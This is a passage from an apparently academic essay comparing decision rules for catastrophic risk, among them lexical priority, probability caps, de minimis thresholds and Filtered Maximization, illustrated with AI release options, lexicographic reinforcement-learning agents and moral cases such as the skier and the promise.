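In this notation, an option's value is −p + bε, which carries the same information as the pair (−p, b). Dividing by ε gives b − pω, where ω = 1/ε is infinitely large. This is the expected-value formula with ω as the catastrophe loss. Unlike with ordinary infinity, multiplying ω by different probabilities gives different values, so 0.0001ω is smaller than 0.0005ω. The table compares these scores for the release options and a fifth option, Safer Limited, which has the same benefit as Limited and a risk only one in a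 billion higher than Hold's.

| Option | Loss of infinity | Vector | Loss of ω | Loss of 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −∞ | (−0.0001, 0) | −0.0001ω | −15 |
| Limited | −∞ | (−0.0005, 40) | 40 − 0.0005ω | −35 |
| Staged | −∞ | (−0.0009, 70) | 70 − 0.0009ω | −65 |
| Full | −∞ | (−0.0030, 100) | 100 − 0.0030ω | −350 |
| Safer Limited | −∞ | (−0.000100001, 40) | 40 − 0.000100001ω | 25 |

Hold ranks first and Safer Limited second in both the vector and ω columns. The two rankings would differ only if probabilities could also be infinitesimal. Pedersen and Alexander allow this, partly so that a possible event never has to be given the same zero probability as an impossible one. An extra risk of 30ε times a loss of ω is an expected loss of 30, which a benefit of 40 outweighs, so trade-offs return for infinitesimal risks. But no engineer estimates an infinitesimal probability of meltdown,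 so in practice the vector and ω versions are the same rule.

In the last column, the loss L is finite, at 150,000, and expected value ranks the original four options in exactly the lexical order. In general, if no two options differ in benefit by more than B, and any two different risks differ by at least d, any L above B/d reproduces the lexical ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues make a related point about AI agents, for which a single reward may be enough if the environment is fixed and known. Once Safer Limited is added, however, the developer would need an L above 40 billion to rank Hold above it, and an option with a still smaller extra risk would need a larger L.

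If benefits have an upper limit, a finite loss L also limits the added risk that any benefit can justify. Suppose that no release can be worth more than 100 and that L is 100,000. Then no release can justify a risk more than 100/100,000, or 0.10 percentage points, above the risk of holding back. This limit gives some of the protection of a cap without violating continuity or independence. Unlike a cap, it applies to the difference in risk between options, and smaller increases in risk still count against a release. But it depends on benefits being limited, which people who expect an enormous future would dispute.

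### When benefit gets a vote

Under lexical priority, benefit matters only when the risks are exactly equal, so the developer must choose Hold over Safer Limited. But real risk estimates come from data and judgment, so the developer will seldom know which of two such similar risks is lower.

Suppose that the developer could simulate each release and count the catastrophes. At a true risk of 0.01%, it would need about 100 trillion simulations of each release to reduce the standard error of the estimated risk to one in a billion. With fewer, random error will often determine whether Hold or Safer Limited seems safer. The developer would then be making a choice worth 40 units on the basis of noise, because the rule ranks any difference in estimated risk above any benefit.

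A defender can reply that a tiny measured difference should not count as a real one. This is sensible, but it changes the rule, because the developer now needs to decide how large a difference must be before it counts.

### A lexical model of the precautionary principle

Philosophers have used the two-number utility to make the precautionary principle precise. Under the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This guides a government's attitude more than its choice, and critics have argued that nobody can turn it into a coherent decision rule. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches responded in 2021 with a model that Stefánsson (2024) describes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. A harm threshold separates catastrophic outcomes from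 others. One utility function, u₁, is −1 for a catastrophic outcome and 0 otherwise, and a second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The decision-maker chooses the option with the higher expected u₁ and uses expected u₂ to break ties.

The criticism depended on the assumption that a better chance of a good outcome can offset some noticeable increase in the chance of catastrophe. Bartha and DesRoches avoid the incoherence by rejecting that assumption, and their rule satisfies every axiom of expected utility except continuity. When no outcome crosses the harm threshold, every u₁ is zero, so the rule ranks options by expected u₂ alone and reduces to ordinary expected utility.

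The model does not need precise probabilities when one option carries no catastrophic risk. *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne 2023) illustrates this with the exclusion of men who have sex with men from donating blood, a policy that health authorities defended as a precaution against HIV. If passing the virus to a recipient is the only catastrophe, and excluding the donors removes that risk, any positive probability of transmission requires exclusion, so nobody has to estimate it. In the release example, every option carries some risk, so the developer has to know which risk is lowest, and small errors in the estimates can matter.

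Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne use the case to ask what happens when discrimination may itself be a catastrophe. They imagine that Anna puts transmission on a higher level than discrimination, so she excludes the donors whenever transmission is possible. Bob puts discrimination higher, so he never excludes them. Carmen thinks the two harms are comparable and puts them on one level, with −1 for a transmission and −α for the discrimination. She excludes the donors only if the probability of transmission is greater than α. Carmen trades one catastrophe against the other, but she would not trade either for a lesser benefit. Each verdict depends largely on how the harms are ordered, which is an input to the model.

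### Several catastrophes and one budget

Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the model to several possible catastrophes. If equally bad catastrophes can occur together, the decision-maker minimizes their expected number. If the catastrophes are terminal, meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference, the decision-maker instead minimizes the probability that one occurs. Human extinction is the clearest candidate for a terminal catastrophe. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of causing three catastrophes at once, and another has a 2% chance of causing one. The expected numbers are 0.03 and 0.02, so the second policy is better if the catastrophes are not terminal. If they are terminal, the first policy is better because it is half as likely to cause any catastrophe.

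Steel and Bartha also prove results on how to divide resources among several catastrophic risks under different assumptions. To see why the assumptions matter, suppose a government has four units of money to spend on two threats. Spending x on a pandemic reduces its probability to 0.4%/(1 + x), and spending y on a reactor accident reduces its probability to 0.1%/(1 + y). The government minimizes the expected number of catastrophes by spending three units on the pandemic and one on the reactor, which leaves probabilities that sum to 0.15%. Spending everything on the pandemic would leave 0.18%. Splitting the money is better because each additional unit spent on the same threat reduces its probability by less. If each unit always removed the same amount of risk, and removed more from the pandemic than from the reactor, the government would spend only on the pandemic until it had eliminated that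 risk.

This calculation seems to leave no money for schools or roads, because more spending always removes a little more risk, so a government with a larger budget should also spend all of it on prevention. Steel and Bartha argue that their model can nonetheless recommend a balance between preventing disasters and other concerns. It could do so if prevention stopped working at some point, so that further spending left the risk unchanged and ordinary benefits broke the tie. It could also do so if priority goes to reducing the long-run risk of catastrophe, as Stefánsson holds. A government that ruined its economy to prevent one pandemic could be less able to prevent the next, so spending on schools might reduce the long-run risk. The schools would then receive money because they help prevent catastrophe, and their other benefits would still count only in a tie.

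### The pragmatic defence

Stefánsson reports that Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical model on practical grounds, without relying on the claim that catastrophes really are infinitely worse than everything else. They argue that the model can be justified in two kinds of situation. In the first, a high-stakes decision cannot wait, but the probabilities and utilities are too uncertain for a standard calculation. In the second, a person's preferences are effectively discontinuous within the realistic range of probabilities and utilities, even if continuity would hold outside it. Steel and Bartha similarly describe the lexical model as a "sufficiently good approximation" that may lead to better results than a model requiring precise probabilities.

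The last column of the table shows when the second argument works. A developer with a finite L of 150,000 makes the same choices among the original four options as one who gives catastrophe absolute priority, and using the lexical rule saves the trouble of estimating L. But the approximation is good only because the risks of those options differ by at least 0.04 percentage points. If Safer Limited is added, the same developer would make a serious mistake by following the lexical rule. The lexical rule's simplicity is therefore most useful when the options differ clearly in risk.

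Stefánsson accepts that the model may often be justified in practice but finds it hard to believe as an account of what matters. One objection uses the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Before its first run in 2008, some critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, and courts dismissed the critics' claims. Stefánsson thinks this was the right outcome, but that nobody was entitled to be 100% certain the critics were wrong. If the experiment added any chance of extinction, lexical priority would have required CERN to abandon it, whatever physicists hoped to learn.

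One could reply that abandoning the experiment may also have increased the risk of extinction, perhaps because its results would someday help prevent another disaster. That could reverse the verdict, but the decision would then depend on comparing two tiny and highly speculative probabilities. The argument for lexical priority was that it gives clear guidance when probabilities are hard to estimate, but here it gives very little.

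### Allowing some slack

Lexical priority becomes less extreme if the decision-maker tolerates a small departure from the lowest possible risk. Under a lexicographic rule with slack, the developer finds the safest option, keeps every option whose risk is within some margin δ of the lowest, and chooses the most beneficial of those. Hold's risk is 0.01%, so a margin of 0.09 percentage points keeps every option with a risk of up to 0.10%, and the developer chooses Staged, as under the chance constraint. With a margin of 0.04 percentage points the developer chooses Limited, and with no margin it chooses Hold.

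Unlike a fixed cap, a margin moves with the safest option's risk. If an outside danger added 0.10 percentage points to every option's risk, Roumasset's rule would lead the developer to Hold, as before, but a developer with a margin of 0.09 would still choose Staged. This seems reasonable if the developer can do nothing about the outside danger, but much less so if all the options are dangerous because the developer has neglected to find a safer one.

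The margin also makes choices depend on options that nobody takes. With a margin of 0.05 percentage points, the developer can accept a risk of up to 0.06% and chooses Limited. If Hold became unavailable, Limited would be the safest option, the limit would rise to 0.10%, and the developer would switch to Staged. The problem is worse when the options are compared two at a time, because the developer's preferences then form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Limited beats Hold and Staged beats Limited, because the risks in each pair are within the margin and the riskier option has the greater benefit. But Hold beats Staged, because their risks differ by 0.08 percentage points, which is more than the margin. A fixed cap does not cause this problem, since it allows or rules out each option regardless of what else is available.

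A related change is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, which lawyers call a *de minimis* risk. In Smith's version, the decision-maker removes these outcomes, rescales the remaining probabilities and compares the vectors as before. With a threshold just above 0.09%, Hold, Limited and Staged all count as having no risk of catastrophe, and the developer chooses Staged for its benefit. Full keeps its risk of 0.30% and ranks below all three. If every option were above the threshold, the developer would choose the safest. For a single all-or-nothing catastrophe, this ranking is the same as Roumasset's, but it depends on describing the catastrophe as one outcome instead of many smaller ones. Moral theories with probability thresholds have the same problem.

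Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne describe another mixture, in which a person can give catastrophe a finite weight when its probability is below some level q and absolute priority when it is above q. This resembles the variant of the chance constraint that keeps the cap and maximizes b − pL below it.

### Agents that act over many steps

Lexical priority has a clearer advantage over a cap when an agent acts repeatedly. In a Markov decision process, a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. It is stationary if it stays the same over time, and deterministic if it never randomizes between actions.

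Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to such agents with an axiom of memorylessness. Under this axiom, past events do not change how the agent ranks the possible futures, unless an event ends the process and makes all futures equivalent. In the two-number case, suppose that an event earns a reward r and that what follows has a safety score s and a benefit score v. The whole sequence then scores

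(s, (1 + s)r + γv),

where γ is a multiplier that usually gives later rewards less weight. If the agent earns 10 now, faces a 10% chance of catastrophe later, and has a future benefit score of 5 and a γ of 0.9, the result is (−0.1, 0.9 × 10 + 0.9 × 5), or (−0.1, 13.5). The factor 1 + s is the probability that no catastrophe follows. Even a reward that the agent has already earned counts only if the agent stays safe, because every sequence that ends in catastrophe has the same value. In this model, a catastrophe tomorrow and one in a thousand years are equally bad.

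One of their examples gives an agent four moves on a small map where leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. From one starting point, the agent turns away from a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally dangerous, so it goes towards the reward. The agent therefore needs to track both the probability of catastrophe and the expected reward, and no single running total is enough.

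With finitely many states and actions, the policy that Shakerinava and colleagues prove best for a lexical agent from every starting state is stationary and deterministic. The agent can find it by choosing, in each state, the action with the best list of long-run values. The same holds for ordinary decision processes with a single reward, so the result does not depend on continuity.

The proof assumes that every objective in the list is discounted. The safety model doesn't discount the safety score, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. The conclusion still holds if rewards are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions. In each state, the agent can discard every action that raises the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe, and any policy that uses only the remaining actions achieves that lowest probability. The agent then chooses among these policies to maximize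 discounted reward, with each reward multiplied by the chance of remaining safe. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so it has a stationary, deterministic policy that is best from every state.

Constrained decision processes have no such guarantee. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the best choice in the left state depends on how often the agent starts there. A lexical agent that ranked safety above reward would stay in that state however often it started there, because moving reduces safety.

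The lexical agent is consistent, but it gives up every benefit that involves any avoidable risk. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a path-finding task where the direct route to a target crosses an unsafe region. An agent with a finite penalty for danger, or a cap above zero, may cut through the region to save distance. A lexical agent goes around it, as does an agent with a cap of zero. The two match here because a completely safe route exists. Without one, a cap of zero would allow nothing, and the lexical agent would take the least dangerous route. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that cannot be traded against each other may be uncommon in practice. They suggest that keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment that it must not leave, might be a suitable case.

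Researchers had already built algorithms for such agents, and Shakerinava and colleagues review several. Gábor and colleagues (1998) studied the problem in reinforcement learning. Wray and colleagues (2015) developed a version of value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates estimates of long-run reward, and proved that it converges if each goal has some slack. Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved convergence for two families of learning algorithms, one that estimates the value of each action and one that adjusts the policy directly. They also tested these algorithms on benchmarks. Hahn and colleagues (2021) showed how an agent can learn prioritized goals written in a formal logic without first building a model of its environment. Others have applied lexicographic methods to city driving, ranking safety above other goals.

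These results show that lexicographic agents can learn, but Shakerinava and colleagues still describe the optimization as challenging. Part of the difficulty is the one the developer faced when choosing between Hold and Safer Limited. An agent that learns from experience has only estimates of each action's risk, and two estimates will rarely be exactly equal. Unless the agent treats nearly equal risks as ties, its lower-priority goals will almost never affect what it does. Whoever sets the tolerance for ties also decides how much extra risk the agent will accept for a reward.

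## Probability thresholds inside lexical moral theories

Moral philosophers arrived at a cap on probability separately, starting from absolute prohibitions, which forbid a kind of act however good its consequences would be. Kant held that people must always keep their promises, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish someone knowingly for a crime they did not commit. People can easily apply such a prohibition when they know what kind of act they are about to perform. They rarely know this for certain, so its defenders must decide how large a risk of violating it a person may take.

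### The skier

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem with a case about a skier. As Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, the skier will set off an avalanche that kills ten innocent people, and a bystander can save them only by shooting the skier dead. The bystander's moral theory requires killing a culpable attacker to protect others, but absolutely prohibits killing someone who is a threat by accident. The bystander can't tell whether the skier knows about the people below.

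If there is a 1% chance that the skier is innocent, not shooting means letting ten people die to avoid a small risk of wrongdoing. If the chance is 99%, shooting looks much like the act the theory prohibits. A natural view is that the prohibition takes effect at some probability in between.

Some absolutists would not accept the example. Anscombe and Robert Nozick, among others, thought a person may kill even an innocent threat. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) therefore relies on criminal trials, because the ban on punishing the innocent is much less controversial.

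### Huemer's three answers

Huemer imagines a choice between two acts. One produces a large quantity of some lesser good but has a probability p of violating a higher requirement. The other certainly respects the requirement but produces none of the good. A believer in lexical priority can give three answers:

- Zero risk tolerance: if p is above 0, the person must refuse the risky act, however much good it would do.
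- Maximal risk tolerance: if p is below 1, the person should take the risk when the good is large enough.
- Risk threshold: there is some probability t between 0 and 1. Above t the person must refuse, and below t they should take the risk when the good is large enough.

Huemer objects that zero tolerance demands far too much. Any act might break a promise the person has forgotten making, so an absolute ban on risking a broken promise would prohibit every act. A court that tolerated no risk of punishing the innocent could never convict anyone. Zero tolerance is just as extreme when the higher-priority requirement is to produce something. Derek Parfit suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, is worse than losing any quantity of lesser goods. If so, and if any chance of a masterpiece takes priority over lesser goods, all charitable money should go to training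 artists, since nearly anyone has a tiny chance of producing one.

One way to defend zero tolerance is to prohibit only what people can be certain of, such as their own intentions. Under an absolute form of the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm the innocent intentionally, but sometimes permissible to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but may be certain of not intending it. Huemer replies that people could have intentions they are unaware of. More seriously, a pilot who deliberately kills a particular person may still be uncertain whether that person is innocent, so the prohibition must again account for probability.

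Maximal tolerance has the opposite fault. Almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. A judge could convict a defendant who was 99% likely to be innocent if the conviction did enough good.

In the release example, strict zero tolerance would rule out all four options. Lexical priority is a milder version that only requires minimizing the risk. Under maximal tolerance, a large enough benefit would justify a release with a 99% chance of catastrophe. The threshold view caps the probability of catastrophe at t. Because Huemer leaves open how much good is enough to justify a risk below t, the view also covers the variant in which the developer maximizes b − pL under the cap.

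Huemer rejects thresholds as well, because they can allow each of two acts but forbid doing both. He recommends giving up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to occur counts against an act with a finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight pW. Expected value treats a catastrophe the same way, with L in place of W. A person could set W very high, but an absolutist will object that a large enough benefit would still justify even a sure violation.

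### A separate limit for each person

Jackson and Smith use an example of two skiers on separate slopes to make the same complaint about thresholds. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the prohibition protects individuals, so the threshold should apply to the risk that each individual faces. The bystander may then shoot both skiers if each is unlikely enough to be innocent, even when it is quite likely that one of them is. This approach also permits criminal justice, even though courts are nearly certain to punish some innocent people every year, because any given innocent person faces only a small risk of punishment.

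Huemer answers with a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many times more lives than it would kill. The limit on individual risk is 10%. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can bomb a building that holds 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that all are combatants. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which will certainly kill a million innocent people. The rule prohibits only the shooting, because the brother's risk is above 10%, so it would require the soldier to destroy a city if his only other option were to shoot the brother.

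The individual limit does little for the catastrophes people most want to cap. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability of the catastrophe, so the individual limit is the same as an ordinary cap. The two differ for smaller disasters, where the individual limit is dangerous. A limit of 0.10% would not prohibit a plan that was certain to destroy one of a thousand equally large cities chosen at random, because each resident's risk would be exactly 0.10%. This counterexample seems decisive against using the individual limit alone.

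### A threshold derived from stochastic dominance

Critics also complain that any threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle that nearly everyone accepts, which is that we should not choose stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Choosing the dominated option is therefore hard to defend. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket pays less if the coin lands heads, but it dominates because it offers the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2.

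Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If there was one, keeping it is better than any other result and breaking it is worse than any other, which Tarsney represents with plus and minus infinity. The table shows the chance of each result or a better one when the probability of a promise is 50%.

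| Result at least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (−∞) | 100% | 100% |
| Painting without a promise (5) | 100% | 50% |
| The game without a promise (20) | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise (+∞) | 50% | 0% |

Painting dominates, so the person should paint. At a probability of 49%, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20, while painting has a 49% chance, and neither option dominates. The threshold is therefore 50%. It drops to 40% if the team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10.

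Infinite values cause no problems here because the argument never multiplies them by probabilities. But the resulting threshold is very lax, as Tarsney acknowledges. A judge should not feel free to punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney presents the threshold as a minimum standard, to which an absolutist can add stricter principles.

The argument helps even less with the release example. Full has a 99.70% chance of a benefit of 100 and Hold has no chance of one, so Hold cannot dominate Full however bad the catastrophe is. Tarsney's threshold appears because keeping a promise is treated as infinitely good, as well as breaking one as infinitely bad. If the developer gave an infinite positive value to stopping a release that would have ended in catastrophe, the threshold would be around 50%, which is 500 times the cap. Tarsney notes that the threshold can fall close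 to zero for an agent who is also very uncertain about other things that affect the value of every option. Its level then depends on that uncertainty, which seems an odd basis for a safety limit.

Tarsney answers the two-skier problem by applying the threshold to single choices and never to combinations of them. The bystander may shoot each skier, and so may shoot both. Jackson and Smith imagine a marksman who can hit both with one bullet, and Tarsney replies that this is still two choices carried out by one movement. But if the marksman can only hit both or neither, there is one choice, and its combined risk may exceed the threshold. When it does, shooting both with one bullet is permissible only if the marksman could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback of the view.

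### Ignoring small risks

Other philosophers keep the list of utilities that represents lexical priority but change how it treats small probabilities. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, imagines an official deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy it, but the official believes no amount of enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death. If she raises the limit, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a safety loss of 1,000. If she keeps it, pedestrians will be complacent, and there is a 45% chance that they will be careless, with a loss of 2. The expected safety scores are −1 for raising the limit and −0.9 for keeping it, so under lexical priority she must keep it, even though raising it is almost certain to be safe.

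Lee-Stronach's solution is to leave very improbable possibilities out of the decision. With a threshold of 1 to 99, the official ignores the careless pedestrians in the first case, where the odds are 1 to 999, but considers them in the second. In the first case, raising the limit then has a safety score of 0 and is the better choice.

The official would ignore the 0.1% possibility even if the loss were a million instead of 1,000, as long as the threshold stayed the same. Lee-Stronach would reply that the threshold should change too, to whichever level gives the best expected moral results when people follow it as a rule, given the stakes, the time available and the quality of their information. An official who investigated every far-fetched conspiracy theory would make worse decisions about safety.

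This is a sensible defence of ignoring far-fetched possibilities, but it does not seem to justify a 0.10% threshold for the developer, which has already estimated that Staged is nine times as risky as Hold. Because Lee-Stronach still puts safety first when setting the threshold, the developer should ignore this difference only if considering it would make the developer less safe overall. Otherwise, it should choose Hold. Lee-Stronach's threshold therefore preserves lexical priority as a goal, but also much of its severity.

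Martin Smith (not the Smith who co-wrote the skier case) applies the same idea to everyday risks. A short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache has a tiny chance of killing someone, so lexical priority would forbid it. If the risk counts as *de minimis*, a person may make the trip. Smith says only that people may ignore such risks, and leaves open whether they may also take them into account.

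### A cap and a de minimis rule

A de minimis rule and a cap both make small differences in risk irrelevant, so they are easy to confuse. Above the limit, however, a cap rejects every option, while a de minimis rule keeps lexical priority. The table compares the two rules at a limit of 0.10%.

| Situation | Cap | De minimis rule |
|---|---|---|
| The four original options | Staged | Staged |
| Only Full and a wider release (benefit 200, risk 0.40%) are available | Neither | Full |
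| The developer lists Full's 0.30% risk as four separate accidents of 0.075% each | Staged | Full |

The de minimis rule and the cap agree whenever at least one option is below the limit and the developer treats catastrophe as a single outcome. When every option is above the limit, the de minimis rule still ranks them, and no benefit can make up for the wider release's extra 0.10 percentage points of risk. The de minimis rule therefore preserves more of lexical priority than a cap does.

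The last row shows the weakness of the de minimis rule. Each of the four accidents has a probability of 0.075%, which is small enough to ignore under the rule, so Full counts as perfectly safe. A cap on the total probability still counts the combined risk of 0.30%, however the developer lists the accidents.

### How the description changes the verdict

Smith regards the dependence of verdicts on how outcomes are divided as a threat to the whole framework. In his example, a person can give a friend with a headache a pill from a pile of 10 million. Ten of the pills are poisonous, and the person ignores any outcome with a probability below one in 5 million. If the friend being poisoned counts as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and the person must not give the friend a pill. If each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and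 the person may give the friend a pill. Expected value and lexical priority don't have this problem, since splitting an outcome leaves its total contribution unchanged.

Describing outcomes as finely as possible makes matters worse, because every pill, harmless or not, is then a separate outcome with a probability of one in 10 million. The person has to ignore all of them, which leaves no probability to rescale, so the calculation has no answer, a result Smith calls a collapse.

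Separating outcomes only when they differ in how bad they are does not help either. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two commanders who each want to test a missile with a 0.4% chance of going astray, and who ignore probabilities below 0.3%. If it went astray, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with equal probability, one holding 99 civilians and the other 101. Boris must not test his missile, but Doris may test hers, because each of her possible disasters has a probability of only 0.2%.

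Lee-Stronach's threshold prevents the collapse because it compares each possibility with the most probable one. Something is always the most probable, so the official can never ignore everything. But the verdicts still depend on how the possibilities are described. If the person lists the ten poisonous pills separately and groups all the painkillers together, each poisonous pill is about 10 million times less likely than a painkiller and drops out. Listing every pill separately makes them all equally likely, so none drops out. Smith proves that, if outcomes can be divided without limit, any possible outcome can be made the only one that counts.

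Lee-Stronach also argues that the background moral theory should settle how to describe a decision. An official who cares about fairness might consider the risks to particular groups separately, such as children who are out at weekends, but for a nuclear disaster that threatens everyone equally, only the overall probability might matter. This is a good answer for catastrophes. If the developer always counts every route to catastrophe as one outcome and uses a plain probability limit, the risks of the four accidents add up to 0.30% and the developer rejects Full. But the rule works because the developer has agreed to add the risks together, as under a cap.

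Smith's own solution is to use abnormality instead of probability to decide which risks to ignore. An outcome's abnormality is the amount of explanation it would call for. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining, perhaps by a brake failure or a sudden loss of consciousness. Drawing a poisonous pill at random from a pile that contains some would need no such explanation. A person may therefore ignore the crash but never the poison, even if only one pill in a billion is poisonous. Probabilities still determine the expected values of the outcomes that are not ignored.

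Each outcome has a degree of abnormality, with 0 the most normal. The degree of "A or B" is the lower of the degrees of A and B. Suppose that someone without protection spends an hour in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of infection. The chance of infection in any particular second is tiny, so a probability threshold might allow the person to ignore the risk in every second. But infection in a particular second needs no more explanation than infection at some time during the hour, so it is no more abnormal. Some part of an outcome is always as normal as the whole, so an outcome that must be considered cannot be split into parts that can all be ignored. Splitting an outcome can still change a verdict, but Smith proves that every decision has a level of detail beyond which further splitting changes nothing.

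This also lets Smith answer the example of the dropped $10 bill. Being hit by a car while crossing the street would be abnormal, but losing a gamble would not, so a person can accept the risk of crossing and still refuse the gamble.

In the release example, the verdict would depend on how a catastrophe could happen. If the developer knows that a component fails in 0.09% of staged releases, a failure would need no special explanation. The developer could not ignore it and, if the other options carried the same kind of risk, would have to choose Hold. If a catastrophe would require a series of surprising failures, the developer could ignore it under Staged and perhaps also under Full. Smith's rule therefore solves the problem of descriptions for lexical priority, but it does not limit probability. Smith admits that a highly probable outcome could count as abnormal and finds this troubling,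 though a stricter threshold when the stakes are high would help. This difficulty is serious for catastrophes, since almost any meltdown would seem to call for an explanation.

### Filtered Maximization

Barrington argues that small risks should not be ignored altogether. In one of his examples, Gary can drive to work in a safe car or in a self-driving car that is much safer but otherwise the same. If Gary ignores the small risk of killing someone in the safe car, he has no reason to prefer the self-driving car. He would also be indifferent between the safe car and one that is just as unlikely to crash but would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it did.

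One alternative, which Lee-Stronach also develops, is to put an upper limit on the total value of lesser goods and then maximize expected value. Curing any number of headaches would then be worth less than saving a life, but curing many could outweigh a small chance of saving one. Suppose a life is worth 10, and a donor can either cure 10,000 headaches, worth about 5, or fund mosquito nets with a 1% chance of saving a life, which has an expected value of 0.1. The donor should cure the headaches. If the donor then receives the same sum again, curing another 10,000 headaches is worth only about 0.001, because the total is close to its limit, and the money should go to the nets. Whether a benefit justifies a risk thus depends on how many similar benefits people already have, unless the donor evaluates each gift separately.

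Barrington's proposal, Filtered Maximization, gives each outcome a duty value, which measures how badly it violates a person's absolute duties. The person first discards every act whose expected duty value is below a threshold, then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value, counting possible violations as well as benefits. If killing someone has a duty value of −10 million and the threshold is −1,000, Gary must not take more than a one-in-10,000 risk of killing someone for any benefit. He still prefers the self-driving car, because risks below that limit also count.

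For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, Barrington's theory is equivalent to capping the probability of catastrophe and maximizing b − pL. With L at 10,000 and a threshold of −10, the options have expected duty values of −1, −5, −9 and −30. The developer discards Full, at −30, and chooses Staged, which scores 61. When catastrophes differ in size, the threshold limits expected harm instead of probability, so a 0.05% chance of a catastrophe twice as bad counts the same as a 0.10% chance of the original one. The theory can also rank several duties, with a filter for each level and the highest duties included in every filter.

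Of these proposals, Filtered Maximization is the closest to the compromise between lexical priority and expected value. It keeps the absolutist's claim that no benefit can justify a large enough risk, but gives up the claim that safety comes first when the risk is smaller. Splitting an outcome does not affect it, because expected duty value adds up the way probability does. But the developer now has to assign a size to L.

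Barrington acknowledges that the rule violates independence but thinks it satisfies continuity, because a person following it accepts some risks and rejects others. However, the filter breaks continuity in the same way as a plain cap. It removes the gamble between a benefit of 100 and a catastrophe while the gamble is still worth about 89.9, so no probability of catastrophe makes it exactly as good as a certain 70.

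Barrington leaves open what people should do when every available act fails the filter. One possibility he mentions is to rank the failed acts by duty value and use benefits only to break ties. The developer would then choose Full over the wider release, as under the de minimis rule.

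## Filling the risk allowance, and ALARP as a corrective

Unlike Barrington's filter, a plain chance constraint does not penalize risks below the limit. This leads to risk-filling, in which the developer has no reason to reduce a risk already under the limit and tends to use up whatever risk the limit allows.

### How a safety improvement can raise the risk

Suppose engineers develop safeguards that cut the risk of Full from 0.30% to 0.10% and reduce its benefit by 8 units, to 92. Full with safeguards now meets the cap, so the developer switches to it from Staged. The benefit rises from 70 to 92, but the probability of catastrophe also rises, from 0.09% to 0.10%.

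This may still be a good trade. The developer gains 22 units of benefit for 0.01 percentage points of added risk, which is worthwhile if the catastrophe loss L is below 220,000. With L at 10,000, a developer who maximizes expected value would also choose Full with safeguards, but that developer's risk would fall, because they would otherwise have chosen Full without safeguards.

Under expected value, a safety improvement can also increase total risk. In the earlier example of a release to n thousand users, the cap and expected value with L at 50,000 both led to 100 thousand users. Suppose a free safeguard halves the risk per user. The developer then doubles the release under the cap, which keeps the total risk at 0.10%, but quadruples it under expected value, which doubles the total risk to 0.20%.

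A fault peculiar to the cap is that it gives the developer no reason to reduce risk further once the cap is met, even when doing so would cost little. Suppose a better set of safeguards for Full costs 8.5 instead of 8 and cuts the risk from 0.10% to 0.02%. The developer still buys the cheaper set, because both risks are within the cap. This saves half a unit of benefit but leaves the risk five times as high. With L at 10,000, the better set would have reduced the expected loss by 8. The developer also has no margin for error, since the true risk exceeds the cap if the estimate of 0.10% is even slightly low.

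### Investors under a value-at-risk limit

Financial economists have studied this behaviour closely, because banks use value-at-risk limits, which are chance constraints on large losses. In 1998, regulators began to let large banks use value-at-risk to set their capital reserves. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, asked what a rational investor would do under such a limit.

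Their investor maximizes the expected utility of wealth at the end of a period, subject to a probability of at most α that this wealth falls below some floor. The market is complete, so the investor can buy a claim that pays out only in a chosen state of the world. Claims that pay out when the economy has collapsed are expensive relative to their probability of paying out, because money is scarcest then.

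An example with invented figures shows how the limit works. An investor has $100, logarithmic utility, a floor of $90 and an α of 1%. The economy will be normal, in a slump or in a crash, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Without the limit, logarithmic utility would lead the investor to divide the money in proportion to these probabilities, spending $90 on the normal state, $9 on the slump and $1 on the crash. The table gives the investor's final wealth in each state.

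| Plan | Normal (90% likely; a claim to $1 costs 87 cents) | Slump (9% likely; 11 cents) | Crash (1% likely; 2 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $103.4 | $81.8 | $50.0 |
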